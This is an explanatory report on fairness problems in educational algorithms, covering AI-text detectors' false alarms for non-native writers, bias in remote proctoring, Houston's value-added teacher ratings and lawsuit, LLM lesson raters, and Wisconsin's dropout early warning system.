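Al Ali and colleagues tested Plagramme, a commercial detector, on the English essays from the 2023 study and on Czech essays. They also tested two detectors they had trained on Czech texts. The table gives the false alarm rates, with the averages from the 2023 study in the first row.

| Essays | Detector | Non-native writers | Native writers |
|---|---|---|---|
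| English, from the 2023 study | Seven detectors, average | 61% | 5% |
| English, from the 2023 study | Plagramme | 23% | 0% |
| Czech | Plagramme | 2% | 1% |
| Czech | Word-frequency classifier | 9% | 6% |
| Czech | Fine-tuned language model | 33% | 38% |

Plagramme still flagged 21 of the 91 TOEFL essays, so the gap on this sample has narrowed but not disappeared. Its scores for the English essays were almost unrelated to perplexity, which leaves the remaining gap unexplained. In Czech, none of the detectors was consistently worse for non-native speakers.

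*Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) suggests that part of a measured gap between groups may come from the situations in which a group usually writes, since more regimented writing can look more like a machine's. A timed exam essay with a standard structure is a likely example. Waked, Abdelsalam and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of falsely detecting AI-generated text on academic assessment*, ran handwritten exams from a university writing course through several detectors and found that exams with higher grades tended to get more false flags.

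Setting a stricter threshold for flagging text lowers a detector's false alarm rate, but the detector then usually misses more AI-written work. An audit by Jabarian and Imas (2025), summarised in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, found that open detectors mistook up to 78% of human texts for AI. When the audit capped false alarms at 0.5%, only one commercial detector could still find AI text. Isley and colleagues got their low false alarm rates by counting only the detectors' strictest category. When they also counted essays that GPTZero labelled "mixed" or flagged with less confidence, the false alarm rate per essay rose about tenfold.

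In *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection*, Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues (2025) ran 16 public detectors on 41,743 essays by American students in grades 6 to 12. Most detectors gave higher AI scores to essays by English learners, and for four of them this effect was statistically significant and large enough to matter. Effects of race and gender were mostly small and inconsistent. Most detectors flagged the essays of poorer students less often than those of other students.

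The largest gap for English learners, 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, came from a detector that was no better than guessing at telling human and AI essays apart. The most accurate detector had a gap of 0.001. The researchers also set each threshold so that false alarms and missed AI essays were about equally common. For several detectors, this meant wrongly flagging more than a third of human essays, which is too many for use in any school. The study is good evidence that poor detectors can be biased, but weaker evidence about a good detector with a strict threshold.

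There is less evidence on disability. Chambers and Kelley ran a 2019 AI-text detector on about 60,000 Reddit posts. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% from general forums. The difference remained when they compared extracts of equal length. However, they could not confirm which posters were autistic, and current detectors work differently.

### When students use AI to correct their English

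A detector may correctly find traces of AI in work that breaks no rule. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested abstracts of papers from 2013 to 2015. GPTZero and Pangram flagged none of the originals, but after an LLM lightly edited them, GPTZero flagged 38% and Pangram 64%. If a school allows students to correct grammar with AI, those who need that help most are more likely to be flagged for permitted use. A detector can therefore lead to unequal accusations even if its false alarm rate for work written without AI is the same across groups of students.

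### Honest students accused at a university of 20,000

Suppose a university has 20,000 students, of whom 4,000 are not native speakers of English, and each student submits one essay. In both language groups, 10% of students have an LLM write theirs, and an AI-text detector catches 80% of them. The other 18,000 students are honest. Even a false alarm rate of 1% would lead to 180 false accusations.

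| | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Honest students | 14,400 | 3,600 |
| Falsely flagged if the rate is 1% for both | 144 | 36 |
| Falsely flagged if the rates are 0.5% and 3% | 72 | 108 |
| Share of flags that are false in the unequal case | 5% | 25% |

The total is 180 with or without the gap, so a university that checks only the overall rate will not notice the gap. With the gap, non-native speakers are 20% of honest students but 60% of those falsely accused. A flag is also much weaker evidence against non-native speakers, because one in four of their flags is wrong, compared with about one in 20 for native speakers.

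Checking more essays produces more accusations. If the university checked ten essays from each student and the errors were independent, 9.6% of honest students (1 − 0.99¹⁰), or about 1,720 people, would get at least one false flag. In practice, a student's style is similar from one essay to the next, so fewer students would be affected but some would get several false flags. A disciplinary panel might see repeated flags as strong evidence of cheating when the student's usual style caused all of them.

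### Admissions essays

Detectors can also affect who gets into college. Anderson (2026), who teaches writing to low-income applicants, notes in *AI Literacy and the New Admissions Disadvantage* that the Common App, a shared American application system, treats AI-generated content as fraud, and that colleges rarely disclose how they detect it. Applicants from poorer schools may have had little guidance on what each college allows.

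In the 2025 applications studied by Isley and colleagues, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic ones. Since the researchers had found no gap in false alarms between the two groups before ChatGPT, the difference probably reflects greater AI use by international applicants. Rejecting every flagged applicant would still exclude a larger share of international applicants even if the detector made no mistakes. The programme did not use detectors.

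### How remote proctoring flags students

Proctoring software usually first checks the student's identity, often by comparing their face with a photograph. During the exam, it flags the webcam video if it finds no face or more than one. Depending on the product and settings, it may also track gaze and head movements, listen for voices and record attempts to open other programs. It then marks suspicious moments in the recording or ranks students by how urgently staff should review them.

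Exam proctoring software can wrongly flag a student in two ways. It may misread the video, for instance by failing to find a face that is there. Or it may correctly detect something innocent, such as a student looking at the ceiling to think. Better cameras and face detection would reduce only the first kind of error.

### Skin tone and sex

*Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software* (Yoder-Himes et al., 2022) examined how one widely used product rated several hundred undergraduates during real exams. The software was significantly more likely to flag Black students and students with darker skin for review. It was far more likely to flag women with the darkest skin than darker-skinned men or lighter-skinned students of either sex, a pattern that an analysis of skin tone or sex alone could have hidden.

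The study measured flags rather than proven false alarms, because nobody had an independent record of who cheated, and it covered only one product. Face detection is a plausible explanation for its results, since it can fail when there is little contrast between a face and its background. In 2021 Akash Satheesan, a student researcher, tested the face-detection models he had found in Proctorio, another proctoring product. They missed more than half of the Black faces in a public collection of photographs and a smaller share of the white faces. Those tests used still images, so the failure rate could be quite different in an exam, where the software has many frames to work with.

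### Disabled students

In *How Automated Test Proctoring Software Discriminates Against Disabled Students* (2020), Lydia X. Z. Brown of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, argues that proctoring software can treat disabled students' ordinary behaviour as suspicious. A student with tics may move too much, one with a bowel condition may have to leave the room, and a blind student may use a screen reader that the software blocks or mistakes for another voice.

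*Avoiding the Discriminatory Use of Artificial Intelligence*, civil-rights guidance that the U.S. Department of Education has since rescinded, included two invented cases. In one, proctoring software flagged eye movements caused by a student's vision impairment. In the other, an AI-text detector wrongly flagged two English learners. Such cases show how errors can happen, but there is little data on how often they do. Disabled students are a small and varied group, so their overall error rate could hide a very high rate for students with one condition.

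A university can turn off gaze tracking for a student or offer a different kind of exam, but the student usually has to disclose a disability and ask in advance. This doesn't help students who first learn that gaze tracking is a problem for them when they are accused of cheating.

### What human review can correct

Companies often answer criticism of flags by saying that a person makes the final decision. Human review works best when the reviewer can see what happened. A lecturer who watches an exam recording can tell that the student was present throughout and the software failed to detect their face. But the review comes too late to help a student who lost time during the exam because the software repeatedly prompted them to add more light.

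Human reviewers also find little of the cheating that the software misses. In a 2021 experiment at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, Bergmans and colleagues asked six of 30 students to cheat in an exam monitored by Proctorio. The software flagged none of the six, and a human reviewer caught one.

Even an impartial reviewer can leave the relative gap between groups unchanged. Suppose the software flags 30% of honest students in one group and 10% in another, and a tenth of the flagged recordings in each group contain something innocent that looks like cheating. After review, the university accuses 3% of honest students in the first group and 1% in the second. Far fewer honest students are accused than were flagged, but those in the first group are still three times as likely to be accused. A university could check for this by having staff review a random sample of recordings without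 seeing the flags.

Reviewers have less evidence to work with when judging essays. In the study by Stowe and colleagues, experts were 45% to 53% accurate at judging whether essays were human or AI, about the same as guessing, though they showed no significant bias against any group. Experience with LLMs seems to help. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* describes a 2025 study in which five people who used LLMs daily made only one error on 300 articles. Most teachers have not had their accuracy tested, and those who have already seen a high AI score may find it hard to read the essay with an open mind.

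Hao recommends looking for other evidence, such as typing and revision records or writing done in class. Drafts and typing records can clear a student whose plain style caused the flag. Comparing homework with classwork is riskier for language learners, who may write much better at home because they have time and a dictionary.

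## Rating teachers by their students' test scores: Houston

From 2011 to 2015 the Houston Independent School District, in Texas, rated many of its teachers partly on the growth in their students' test scores, and set out to remove most of the lowest-rated. It used a value-added model, which credits teachers with the gap between their students' actual and expected scores. Raw scores would have been unfair because they depend heavily on how much students knew when they arrived. The fairness of a value-added rating depends on how well the model accounts for the other influences on students' scores. If it accounts for too little, teachers can lose pay or jobs because they teach poor or disabled students.

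### How a value-added model works

Most value-added models start from an equation like this one:

score = a + b × (earlier score) + c × (student and class characteristics) + teacher effect + error

The characteristics may include family income, disability, command of English and the average earlier score of the class. A computer estimates a, b and c from the records of all students. Each student's residual is the actual score minus the predicted score, and the average residual in a class is a first estimate of the teacher's effect.

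This average is noisy, because a few students may guess well or a barking dog may distract the whole class on test day. Statisticians therefore pull it towards zero, the value for an average teacher, by multiplying it by a reliability factor r. For teachers whose quality stays constant, Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2013), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers I*, give a formula equivalent to

r = T ÷ (T + (C + S/n)/k)

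T is the variance of teachers' true effects, C is the variance of shocks that affect a whole class, and S is the variance among individual students that the model cannot explain. Each of the k classes has n students. Smaller classes make S/n larger and r smaller.

Suppose Ms Ortiz teaches 25 fifth-graders, 80% of them from low-income families. Scores are scaled so that the state average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. The fitted equation predicts a student's score as 0.05 + 0.7 × (earlier score), minus 0.1 if the student is from a low-income family. T is 0.0225, C is 0.0196 and S is 0.25.

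| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Average earlier score | −0.40 |
| Predicted average: 0.05 + 0.7 × (−0.40) − 0.1 × 0.8 | −0.31 |
| Actual average | −0.11 |
| Average residual | +0.20 |
| Estimated effect from one class of 25 (r = 0.43) | +0.09 |
| Estimated effect if the class had only 10 students (r = 0.34) | +0.07 |
| Estimated effect from three such classes of 25 (r = 0.70) | +0.14 |

The teacher's students still score below the state average, but her rating is above average because they did better than predicted. More than half of the apparent effect disappears when the estimate is based on one class. A reduction of this size is realistic, since Chetty and colleagues found a reliability of 0.43 when they used one year's elementary mathematics scores to predict a teacher's results the next year.

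The income term also affects the residual. If half the state's students are from low-income families, dropping the term and resetting the constant to zero would raise the prediction for her class to −0.28 and cut the residual to 0.17. In practice the residual would fall by less, because earlier scores would account for part of the effect of income.

### EVAAS and the choice to leave out race and income

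Houston licensed the Education Value-Added Assessment System (EVAAS) from SAS, a software company. Tennessee had used an early version to report on its teachers since 1996. For tests that students take every year, EVAAS measures whether a teacher's students kept their place in the state's distribution of scores. On a scale where the state average is always 50, a class whose average stays at 40 has grown as expected, while a class whose average falls from 40 to 37 has grown less than expected.

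A technical paper by SAS describes the teacher model as "layered", because it carries the effects of earlier teachers forward. In simplified form,

fifth-grade score = state average + effects of the third-, fourth- and fifth-grade teachers + error

The model rates every teacher as average until there is enough evidence to the contrary. It can attribute a student to two teachers, for example 80% to one and 20% to the other, and it can include students with missing scores. For tests that students don't take every year, a second model predicts each student's score from at least three earlier scores.

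Neither model normally includes race, income or disability. SAS argues that each student serves as his or her own control. If poverty has held a student's scores down for years, those scores already reflect it, and the model does not predict a sudden improvement. Tennessee also omits these factors as a matter of policy, because the state does not want to set different expectations for students from different backgrounds, according to SAS's *Statistical Models and Business Rules* (2023). Dallas ISD's *Computing School and Classroom Effective Indices* describes a model that does adjust for limited English, gender, free or reduced-price lunches, special education and neighbourhood income.

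Past scores can account for stable disadvantages but not for new ones. If a family loses its home in November, the previous spring's test score doesn't reflect it. If such events are more common among poor students, their teachers will get some of the blame for the effect on scores.

SAS's main evidence is a set of graphs. In *Busting myths of education value added analysis* (2013), Tennessee schools' growth ratings show almost no relationship with their shares of poor or minority students, and *Topics in Value-Added Modeling* (2023) has a similar graph for poverty in Michigan. But these graphs compare whole schools, and most of the variation in teachers' estimated effects is between teachers in the same school (85% in the data used by Chetty and colleagues). The graphs could therefore hide differences between teachers of advanced classes and other teachers in the same school. Chetty and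 colleagues' model provides better support, because removing all the demographic information made little difference to how well it forecast teachers' effects.

### Dismissals in Houston

Houston divided each teacher's EVAAS estimate by its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty, and sorted the resulting index into five ratings:

| Index | Rating |
|---|---|
| 2 or more | Well above |
| 1 to just under 2 | Above |
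| −1 to just under 1 | No detectable difference |
| −2 to just under −1 | Below |
| Less than −2 | Well below |

The index measures the strength of the evidence that a teacher differs from average, not the size of the difference. An estimate of −3 with a standard error of 1.4 gives an index of −2.1, the lowest rating. The same estimate with a standard error of 2 gives an index of −1.5, one rating higher. Teachers with many students usually have smaller standard errors, so they can get an extreme rating for a smaller effect.

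Student performance made up half of a teacher's appraisal until 2014 and 30% in 2014–15. The rest came from ratings of teaching practice and professional conduct. According to AFT's *Federal Suit Settlement*, a statement by the national teachers' union, the district used the scores for bonuses, appraisals and dismissals.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas described the dismissals in its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017). In 2012 the school district made low value-added scores a reason for not renewing a contract. It also set a goal of retaining no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective based on their EVAAS scores, and it judged principals partly on whether the district met this goal. The district fell far short, though the share of these teachers who left rose from 20% in the 2011–12 school year to 24% and then 25% over the next two years. The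 district said it had never dismissed anyone on the scores alone, but the court found evidence to the contrary, including letters that listed insufficient growth in value-added scores as a reason for termination.

Teachers also alleged that supervisors had to align their ratings of classroom practice with the EVAAS scores. The district denied having such a policy, and the court found enough evidence on both sides to leave the question open. If the allegation was true, the classroom rating was not an independent check on the model, and an error in the score could count twice.

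### The lawsuit and the settlement

The Houston Federation of Teachers and several of its members sued the school district in 2014. Their strongest claim concerned procedural due process, the constitutional right to a fair chance to contest losing a protected interest such as a job. SAS treated the software that produced the scores as a trade secret. The district never checked the scores it received and admitted that teachers could not reproduce their own. Even the teachers' expert, who had much more access to the code than the teachers did, could not reproduce them.

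Correcting a known mistake was also difficult. The district told teachers that changing one person's information would mean paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone else's scores. The court inferred that a teacher could verify one score only with access to the data behind everyone's scores. It relied on an earlier case in which two air traffic controllers had lost their jobs over drug tests after the laboratory destroyed the samples. An appeals court had ruled that the controllers were entitled to test the samples themselves.

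In May 2017 the court refused to dismiss the due process claim. It concluded that teachers had "no meaningful way to ensure correct calculation" of their scores and so risked losing their jobs by mistake. The ruling allowed the claim to go to trial but was not a final judgment against the district. The court did not order SAS to reveal its code. It reasoned that if a secret method is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to stop using it for decisions about teachers' jobs.

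The court rejected the other claims. It held that a government may rationally use a "blunt" tool, as federal courts had held in cases from Florida and Tennessee. It also held that the system was not too vague for teachers to understand what was expected of them. The equal protection claim concerned the treatment of teachers with different scores, not race or sex, so the case did not test whether EVAAS was biased against any group of teachers.

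The district had already let its contract with SAS lapse in 2016. In the October 2017 settlement, it agreed not to use value-added scores to dismiss teachers who could not independently test or challenge them. It also agreed to pay $237,000 in legal costs and to set up a panel that included faculty members to advise on appraisals.

A New York case dealt more directly with bias. Sheri Lederman, a fourth-grade teacher on Long Island, scored 14 out of 20 for student growth in one year and 1 out of 20 the next, although her students had done similarly well in both. In 2016 a state judge, Roger McDonough, threw out the second score as "arbitrary and capricious". He cited evidence of bias against teachers with very high- or low-performing students, the effect of small classes and the unexplained fall in her score. New York's model, unlike EVAAS, adjusted for poverty and disability, but that adjustment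 does not help a teacher whose students already score near the top of the scale. The ruling covered only her score, because the state had since changed its rules.

### Do value-added scores measure teaching?

Economists have argued since 2010 over whether value-added scores reflect teachers' work or the students they are given. Jesse Rothstein, an economist at Berkeley, tested this in *Teacher Quality in Educational Production* (2010). A fifth-grade teacher cannot affect what students learned in fourth grade, so if a value-added model fully accounts for how schools assign students to teachers, knowing a student's fifth-grade teacher should not help predict the student's fourth-grade gains. Rothstein found that it did help predict them in data from North Carolina.

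Schools were therefore sorting students in ways related to their recent progress. This can distort ratings because a student who has had a lucky year tends to fall back the next. A teacher who regularly gets such students will look worse than she is.

*Assessing the Rothstein Test* (Goldhaber and Chaplin, 2012) showed that the test can also flag an unbiased model as biased. Suppose a principal assigns fifth-graders to teachers purely by their fourth-grade scores. Students who gained a lot in fourth grade will tend to end up with particular teachers, so a student's fifth-grade teacher will "predict" the earlier gain. But a model of fifth-grade scores that properly controls for fourth-grade scores already accounts for this sorting. *Assessing Rothstein's critique of teacher value-added models* (Kinsler, 2012) added that the test performs badly in small samples.

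Chetty and colleagues tried to measure the bias directly, using New York City school records and tax data for more than a million children. They looked at how scores changed when teachers moved between schools or grades. Suppose one of a school's four fourth-grade teachers has an estimated effect of +0.20 and leaves, and an average teacher takes over the class. The average estimated effect in that grade falls by 0.05. If the grade's average score also falls by 0.05, the estimate was right, but if it falls by only 0.04, a fifth of the estimated effect was not due to the teacher.

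Chetty and colleagues call this missing share forecast bias. In their preferred analysis, they estimated it at about 3%, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Leaving parents' income and other tax information out of the model added at most 0.3%. Leaving out earlier test scores raised the bias above 40%, so controlling for those scores removed most of the bias. Bacher-Hicks, Kane and Staiger (2014), in *Validating Teacher Effect Estimates*, repeated the test in Los Angeles and also found little bias.

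Rothstein (2017), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*, got the same result in North Carolina but argued that the method was flawed. When better-rated teachers arrived in a grade, the incoming students' scores from the previous year also tended to be higher, which the new teachers could not have caused. A one-point rise in the average teacher estimate went with a 0.144-point rise in those earlier scores, where a valid experiment should show zero. After allowing for this and for classes that the original study had left out, Rothstein estimated forecast bias at around 15%.

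Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff replied in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers* (2017) that the link with earlier scores was largely mechanical. The estimates are calculated from earlier scores, so the same lucky year can raise both. In New York the link shrank from 0.171 to a statistically insignificant 0.052 when they excluded teachers who had taught the same students the year before. They also argued that Rothstein's way of filling in missing estimates created bias. Rothstein's best counter-evidence is that the link also appeared when he used predictions based only on characteristics such as race and free-lunch status, not on test scores. Chetty and colleagues found no such link with parents' income in New York.

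Both sides' figures imply that most of the difference in estimated effects between large groups of teachers is real. Chetty and colleagues point out that 86% of it remains even after Rothstein's adjustments, and they argue that this is enough for a district to expect gains from using the scores. The research on teachers who move does not show whether an individual teacher's score is biased, which matters more to a teacher facing dismissal.

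Forecast bias can even be zero when many individual scores are wrong. Let T be the variance of teachers' true effects, B the variance of the lasting bias in their scores and K the covariance between the two. Then

forecast bias = 1 − (T + K) ÷ (T + B + 2K)

If T = 1, B = 0.25 and K = −0.25, the forecast bias is 1 − 0.75/0.75, or zero, but the standard deviation of the biases in individual scores is still half that of the true effects. This could happen if principals gave the hardest students to the best teachers, making those teachers' scores too low and weaker teachers' scores too high. Chetty and colleagues agree that their method does not measure bias for individual teachers, and say that such bias needs separate study.

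The dispute was also part of the Houston lawsuit, where Rothstein was an expert for the teachers and the district retained John Friedman, one of Chetty's co-authors. The court noted that Rothstein agreed EVAAS scores are correlated with teachers' effects on test results. His agreement helped the district show that its system was rational, but it is consistent with his view that the scores are unfair to some teachers.

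### Teachers with unusual classes

Bias is most likely for teachers whose students differ most from the average. For example, Rothstein says teachers known for helping advanced or struggling students may get similar classes every year. Averaging scores over several years removes luck but not a bias that recurs each year. He estimates that bias of the size he found would lead to about a quarter of teachers being misclassified, even in a best case.

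*Value-Added Modeling of Teacher Effectiveness* (Newton, Darling-Hammond and colleagues, 2010) compared high-school teachers' ratings across different classes. The same teacher typically got a lower rating with less advantaged students, even when the model controlled for student characteristics. Models without those controls further disadvantaged teachers of poor students and English learners. Comparing teachers with themselves is a strong design because it rules out the explanation that worse teachers work with less advantaged students. However, a teacher may really be less effective with some students than with others.

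Expert witnesses for the Houston teachers reported similar patterns in EVAAS. According to the National Education Policy Center's *Houston Lawsuit Update, with Summary of Expert Witnesses' Findings about the EVAAS*, teachers of English learners and of students who often changed schools were less likely to be rated as adding value. The experts also found ceiling effects, which arise when students score so high that the test leaves them little room to improve.

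SAS replies that it checks that every test has enough range to measure both the lowest- and highest-scoring students, and that only 0.14% of Michigan students got a perfect mathematics score two years in a row. That figure is reassuring for most teachers, but less so for teachers of gifted classes, where those few students may be concentrated.

Chetty and colleagues left out classes in which more than a quarter of students received special education, partly because such classes often have several teachers. This was sensible for measuring teachers' effects, but the best-known evidence of low bias therefore does not cover the classes where special education teachers are most likely to work.

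### Bias in classroom observations

The usual alternative is for a principal or trained observer to watch lessons and score them against a list of criteria. Observers can see things that tests miss, but their scores also depend on who is teaching and who is in the class.

*What Explains the Race Gap in Teacher Performance Ratings?* (Steinberg and Sartain, 2021) found that in Chicago, the typical Black teacher ranked at the 37th percentile of observation scores and the typical white teacher at the 55th. Differences between schools explained most of the gap. Differences in poverty, misconduct and earlier achievement between classes in the same school explained the rest. Racial mismatch between teacher and observer did not explain the gap.

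These findings make it unlikely that observers simply marked Black teachers down for their race, but they do not show that the ratings are fair. Black teachers in Chicago more often taught in poorer schools, and if observers give lower scores for the same teaching in such schools, Black teachers as a group are still rated lower. Jiang and Sporte (2016), in *Teacher Evaluation in Chicago*, found no significant difference in value-added scores between white and minority teachers, but minority teachers and men had lower observation scores. School poverty was also more strongly related to observation scores than to value-added scores.

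Other evidence comes from the Measures of Effective Teaching project, which recorded and scored lessons in six large American districts. Steinberg and Garrett (2016), in *Classroom Composition and Measured Teacher Performance*, found that English teachers were more than twice as likely to be rated in the top fifth when they taught the highest-achieving students as when they taught the lowest-achieving ones. Mathematics teachers were more than six times as likely.

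Campbell and Ronfeldt (2018), in *Observational Evaluation of Teachers*, found that male teachers, and teachers with more Black, Hispanic, male or low-achieving students, got lower ratings, and that differences in teaching quality were unlikely to explain this. To check whether better teachers were simply getting better students, they used classes that the project had assigned to teachers at random, along with other comparisons.

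A lesson may go more smoothly when students arrive well prepared, and many observation criteria reward what students do, such as asking good questions. A value-added model at least subtracts an estimate of students' starting points. Districts could adjust observation scores in the same way, but this would also hide any real tendency for teaching to be weaker in poorer schools.

### Where states still use value-added scores

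In the Houston case, the district said that 42 states and the District of Columbia used some measure of student performance to evaluate teachers. That number has since fallen. The National Council on Teacher Quality, a research and advocacy group, counted 30 states that required a measure of student growth in 2022, and not all of these used a value-added model. North Carolina's board of education removed student growth from official evaluations in 2016, according to EdNC (2017), a news site.

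Several states still calculate scores for individual teachers. SAS's *Teaching Effectiveness* (2026), prepared for a teacher-training programme in Tennessee, shows 13,006 ratings statewide for a group of mostly elementary subjects in 2025, of which 2,413 (19%) were in the lowest of five levels. A teacher can appear more than once, because each subject and grade counts separately. South Carolina had teacher-level estimates for 2024–25 from another company, Education Analytics, which describes them in its *South Carolina Teacher VA Technical Report* (2025).

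Elsewhere the scores are tied to extra pay. Utah uses EVAAS for its Teacher Merit Award, according to SAS's *Methodology Overview*. Texas pays more for teachers whom their districts identify as highly effective. The Texas Education Agency (2025) checks the reliability of the districts' ratings by comparing them with results from a statewide value-added model run by SAS. A biased score can still cost a teacher money, but missing a bonus is less serious than losing a job. The loss of a bonus may also be harder to challenge in court. In 2016 a federal court in Tennessee ruled that teachers had no protected property interest in performance bonuses.

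### LLMs as lesson observers

Language models can rate a lesson from a transcript at a fraction of the cost of a trained observer. *All That Glitters* (Hardy, 2025) compared ratings of classroom teaching by human experts, GPT models and smaller language models trained on the experts' ratings. The smaller models did better than human raters on the usual measures of agreement.

Those measures were misleading because the experts often disagreed with one another. Once Hardy allowed for the unreliable human ratings, he found racial bias in both human and model ratings, and signs that the models relied on features of lessons unrelated to good teaching. He estimated that adding the GPT models' ratings to those of human raters would make the results worse. The trained models looked more useful, and on some tasks they could cut the cost of human rating by 80% and reduce bias.

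The label is a human judgement, as in essay scoring, so checking a model against more of the observers' ratings will not reveal a bias the model shares with them, such as giving lower scores to lessons with low-achieving students. A better check would use teachers whose classes were assigned at random, as Campbell and Ronfeldt did with human observers.

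## Predicting who will drop out of high school: Wisconsin

For about a decade, Wisconsin used its Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) to predict whether each of its middle-school students would graduate from high school on time. The state intended the predictions to help students, whereas a flag for cheating or a low rating for a Houston teacher could only hurt the person who got it. This makes the system's mistakes harder to judge. A student wrongly flagged as at risk could get a tutor they didn't need, or their teachers could expect less of them because of the label.

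About 6,000 students a year were dropping out of Wisconsin's public schools, according to the state Department of Public Instruction's fact sheet *Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS)*. The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* reports that in 2022, 94% of white students graduated on time, compared with 82% of Hispanic and 71% of Black students. In 2011 the department asked for $20 million in grants for struggling districts. The governor, Scott Walker, instead cut nearly $800 million from school funding. In 2012 the department began piloting DEWS without the money it had wanted to help schools act on the predictions.

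### How DEWS scored students

Jared Knowles, who designed the model, wrote in *Of Needles and Haystacks* that nearly 225,000 students received a prediction at the start and end of each school year. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest outside account of how the model worked. It had more than 40 inputs. Some described the student's record, such as attendance, suspensions, changes of school and state test scores. Others gave the student's race, sex, disability status, command of English and eligibility for free or reduced-price lunch, a common measure of family income. A third set described the student's classmates, including their average test scores and the share who were not white.

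Every year the department trained a new model for each grade, using the five most recent cohorts whose graduation results it knew. The eighth-grade model for 2020–21, for example, learned from students who had been in eighth grade from 2011–12 through 2015–16. The models combined random forests with gradient-boosted trees, in which each new decision tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones.

The score, from 0 to 100, estimated a student's chance of graduating on time and came with a margin of error. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* explains how the department turned scores into labels, which schools saw in three colours. The last two columns come from Perdomo and colleagues.

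| Label | Rule | Share of students | Graduated on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk (red) | Score plus margin is below 78.5 | 11% | Under 70% |
| Moderate risk (yellow) | Range around the score includes 78.5 | 6% | 83% |
| Low risk (green) | Score minus margin is above 78.5 | 83% | 97% |

The margin was about three points for nearly everyone, so a red label usually meant a score below about 75.5. The department had chosen the 78.5 threshold to get a suitable number of students in each category, but schools could set their own.

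The department says it scored students in grades 6 to 9, while Perdomo and colleagues say grades 5 to 8. The grades probably differ because each score used data from the previous school year.

Counsellors were the main users, especially in high schools planning for new ninth-graders. About two thirds of districts logged in to the dashboard at least once a year between 2018 and 2021. Larger districts and those with lower graduation rates logged in more often. In an informal survey by The Markup, 38% of the 80 districts that replied said they used the predictions. Logging in does not mean that someone looked at the scores, so the survey figure may be closer to actual use.

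### The false alarms that The Markup reported

In April 2023 an investigation by Todd Feathers in The Markup reported that DEWS was wrong nearly three quarters of the time when it predicted that a student would not graduate on time. It also reported that the false alarm rate was 42 percentage points higher for Black students than for white students, and 18 points higher for Hispanic students.

The first finding is less damning than it sounds, because the model gave red labels even to some students it expected to graduate. A student with a score of 74 got a red label, although the model estimated nearly a three-in-four chance that the student would graduate. In PBS Wisconsin's *Todd Feathers on the Wisconsin Dropout Early Warning System* (2023), Feathers said that the department had accepted more false alarms to catch more of the students who would drop out.

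DEWS still missed many of the students who failed to graduate on time. By a rough calculation from the table, about half of them had a red label and more than a third had a green one. The 97% graduation rate among green-labelled students is also easy to overrate, since about 90% of all students in the state graduated on time.

Accounts differ on who first calculated the racial gaps. Privacy International's *Wisconsin schools use early warning system to identify potential dropouts* credits researchers at Berkeley, meaning Perdomo and colleagues. The Markup attributes the figures to the department's internal analysis from 2021. The Markup is the better authority because it had the department's documents. Feathers (2021), in *Agency predictive model documentation (Department of Public Instruction)*, had requested them under the state's open records law. When Perdomo and colleagues compared accuracy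 by race, they put all students who were not white into one group.

The gaps make much more sense as differences in the false alarm rate, the share of on-time graduates who had been labelled high risk, than as differences in the share of red labels that turned out wrong. The Markup's summary suggests the second reading because it mentions the gaps straight after the three-quarters figure. But if about three quarters of all red labels were wrong, and the share was highest for Black students, then at least three quarters of red-labelled Black students must have graduated on time. Only 71% of all Black students did. DEWS would have been picking out Black students who were more likely than other Black students to graduate on time, which is hardly believable for a model that sorted students by risk fairly well.

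### White students first at equal risk

Perdomo and colleagues compared the scores of about 215,000 eighth-graders with their later graduation records. The scores ranked students in roughly the right order but underestimated their chances of graduating. This error was smaller for students who were not white, students from low-income families and students with disabilities.

This greater accuracy could work against those students. About 80% of white students with scores of around 35 graduated, as did about 80% of other students with scores of around 60. A school that helped the lowest-scoring students first would therefore help these white students before the others, although both groups were equally likely not to graduate. The same pattern appeared at every level of risk.

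This can be true even though false alarms fell mainly on Black students, because a false alarm rate is calculated among students who graduated, while calibration concerns students with the same score. The following example uses Wisconsin's 2022 graduation rates, and the other numbers are invented.

| | White students | Black students |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Graduate on time | 940 | 710 |
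| Labelled high risk | 50 | 550 |
| Graduates among those labelled | 40 of 50 (80%) | 330 of 550 (60%) |
| False alarm rate | 40 of 940 (4%) | 330 of 710 (46%) |

The false alarm rate is 42 points higher for Black students, even though a red label is wrong less often for them. Far more Black students score below the cut-off, so far more of the Black students who go on to graduate have a red label. White students with red labels are half as likely to miss graduation as Black students with red labels, so a school that treats all red labels the same gives those white students more help than their risk warrants.

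The two problems need opposite corrections, because calibration conflicts with equal error rates here. Perdomo and colleagues recommend recalibrating the scores so that they mean the same thing for every group. If the number of red labels stayed the same, recalibration would remove the label from some white students and give it to some Black students. More Black students who were going to graduate would then have a red label, and the gap in false alarms would grow. Equalising the false alarm rates would require removing red labels from Black students at real risk.

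It is uncertain how often white students got help first, because the comparison covers the whole state but a counsellor works from a list for one school. A white student with a score of 35 and a Black student with a score of 60 may attend different schools and never compete for the same counsellor's time. Perdomo and colleagues say it is unclear whether DEWS made existing inequalities worse.

### Did the red label help students graduate?

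Perdomo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity to test whether the labels helped students graduate. This method compares people just on either side of a cut-off, who are nearly identical except that they are treated differently. Simply comparing the graduation rates of students with red and green labels cannot show whether the labels helped, because the students differed to begin with.

Let u be a student's score plus the margin of error. A student with a u of 78.4 got a red label and one with a u of 78.6 got a yellow label, though the difference between them is trivial. If more students graduated just below the cut-off than just above it, the label, or the help it led to, is the likely cause. The researchers took students within one point of the cut-off and fitted

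chance of graduating = a + τ × (1 if the label is red, 0 if yellow) + b × (u − 78.5)

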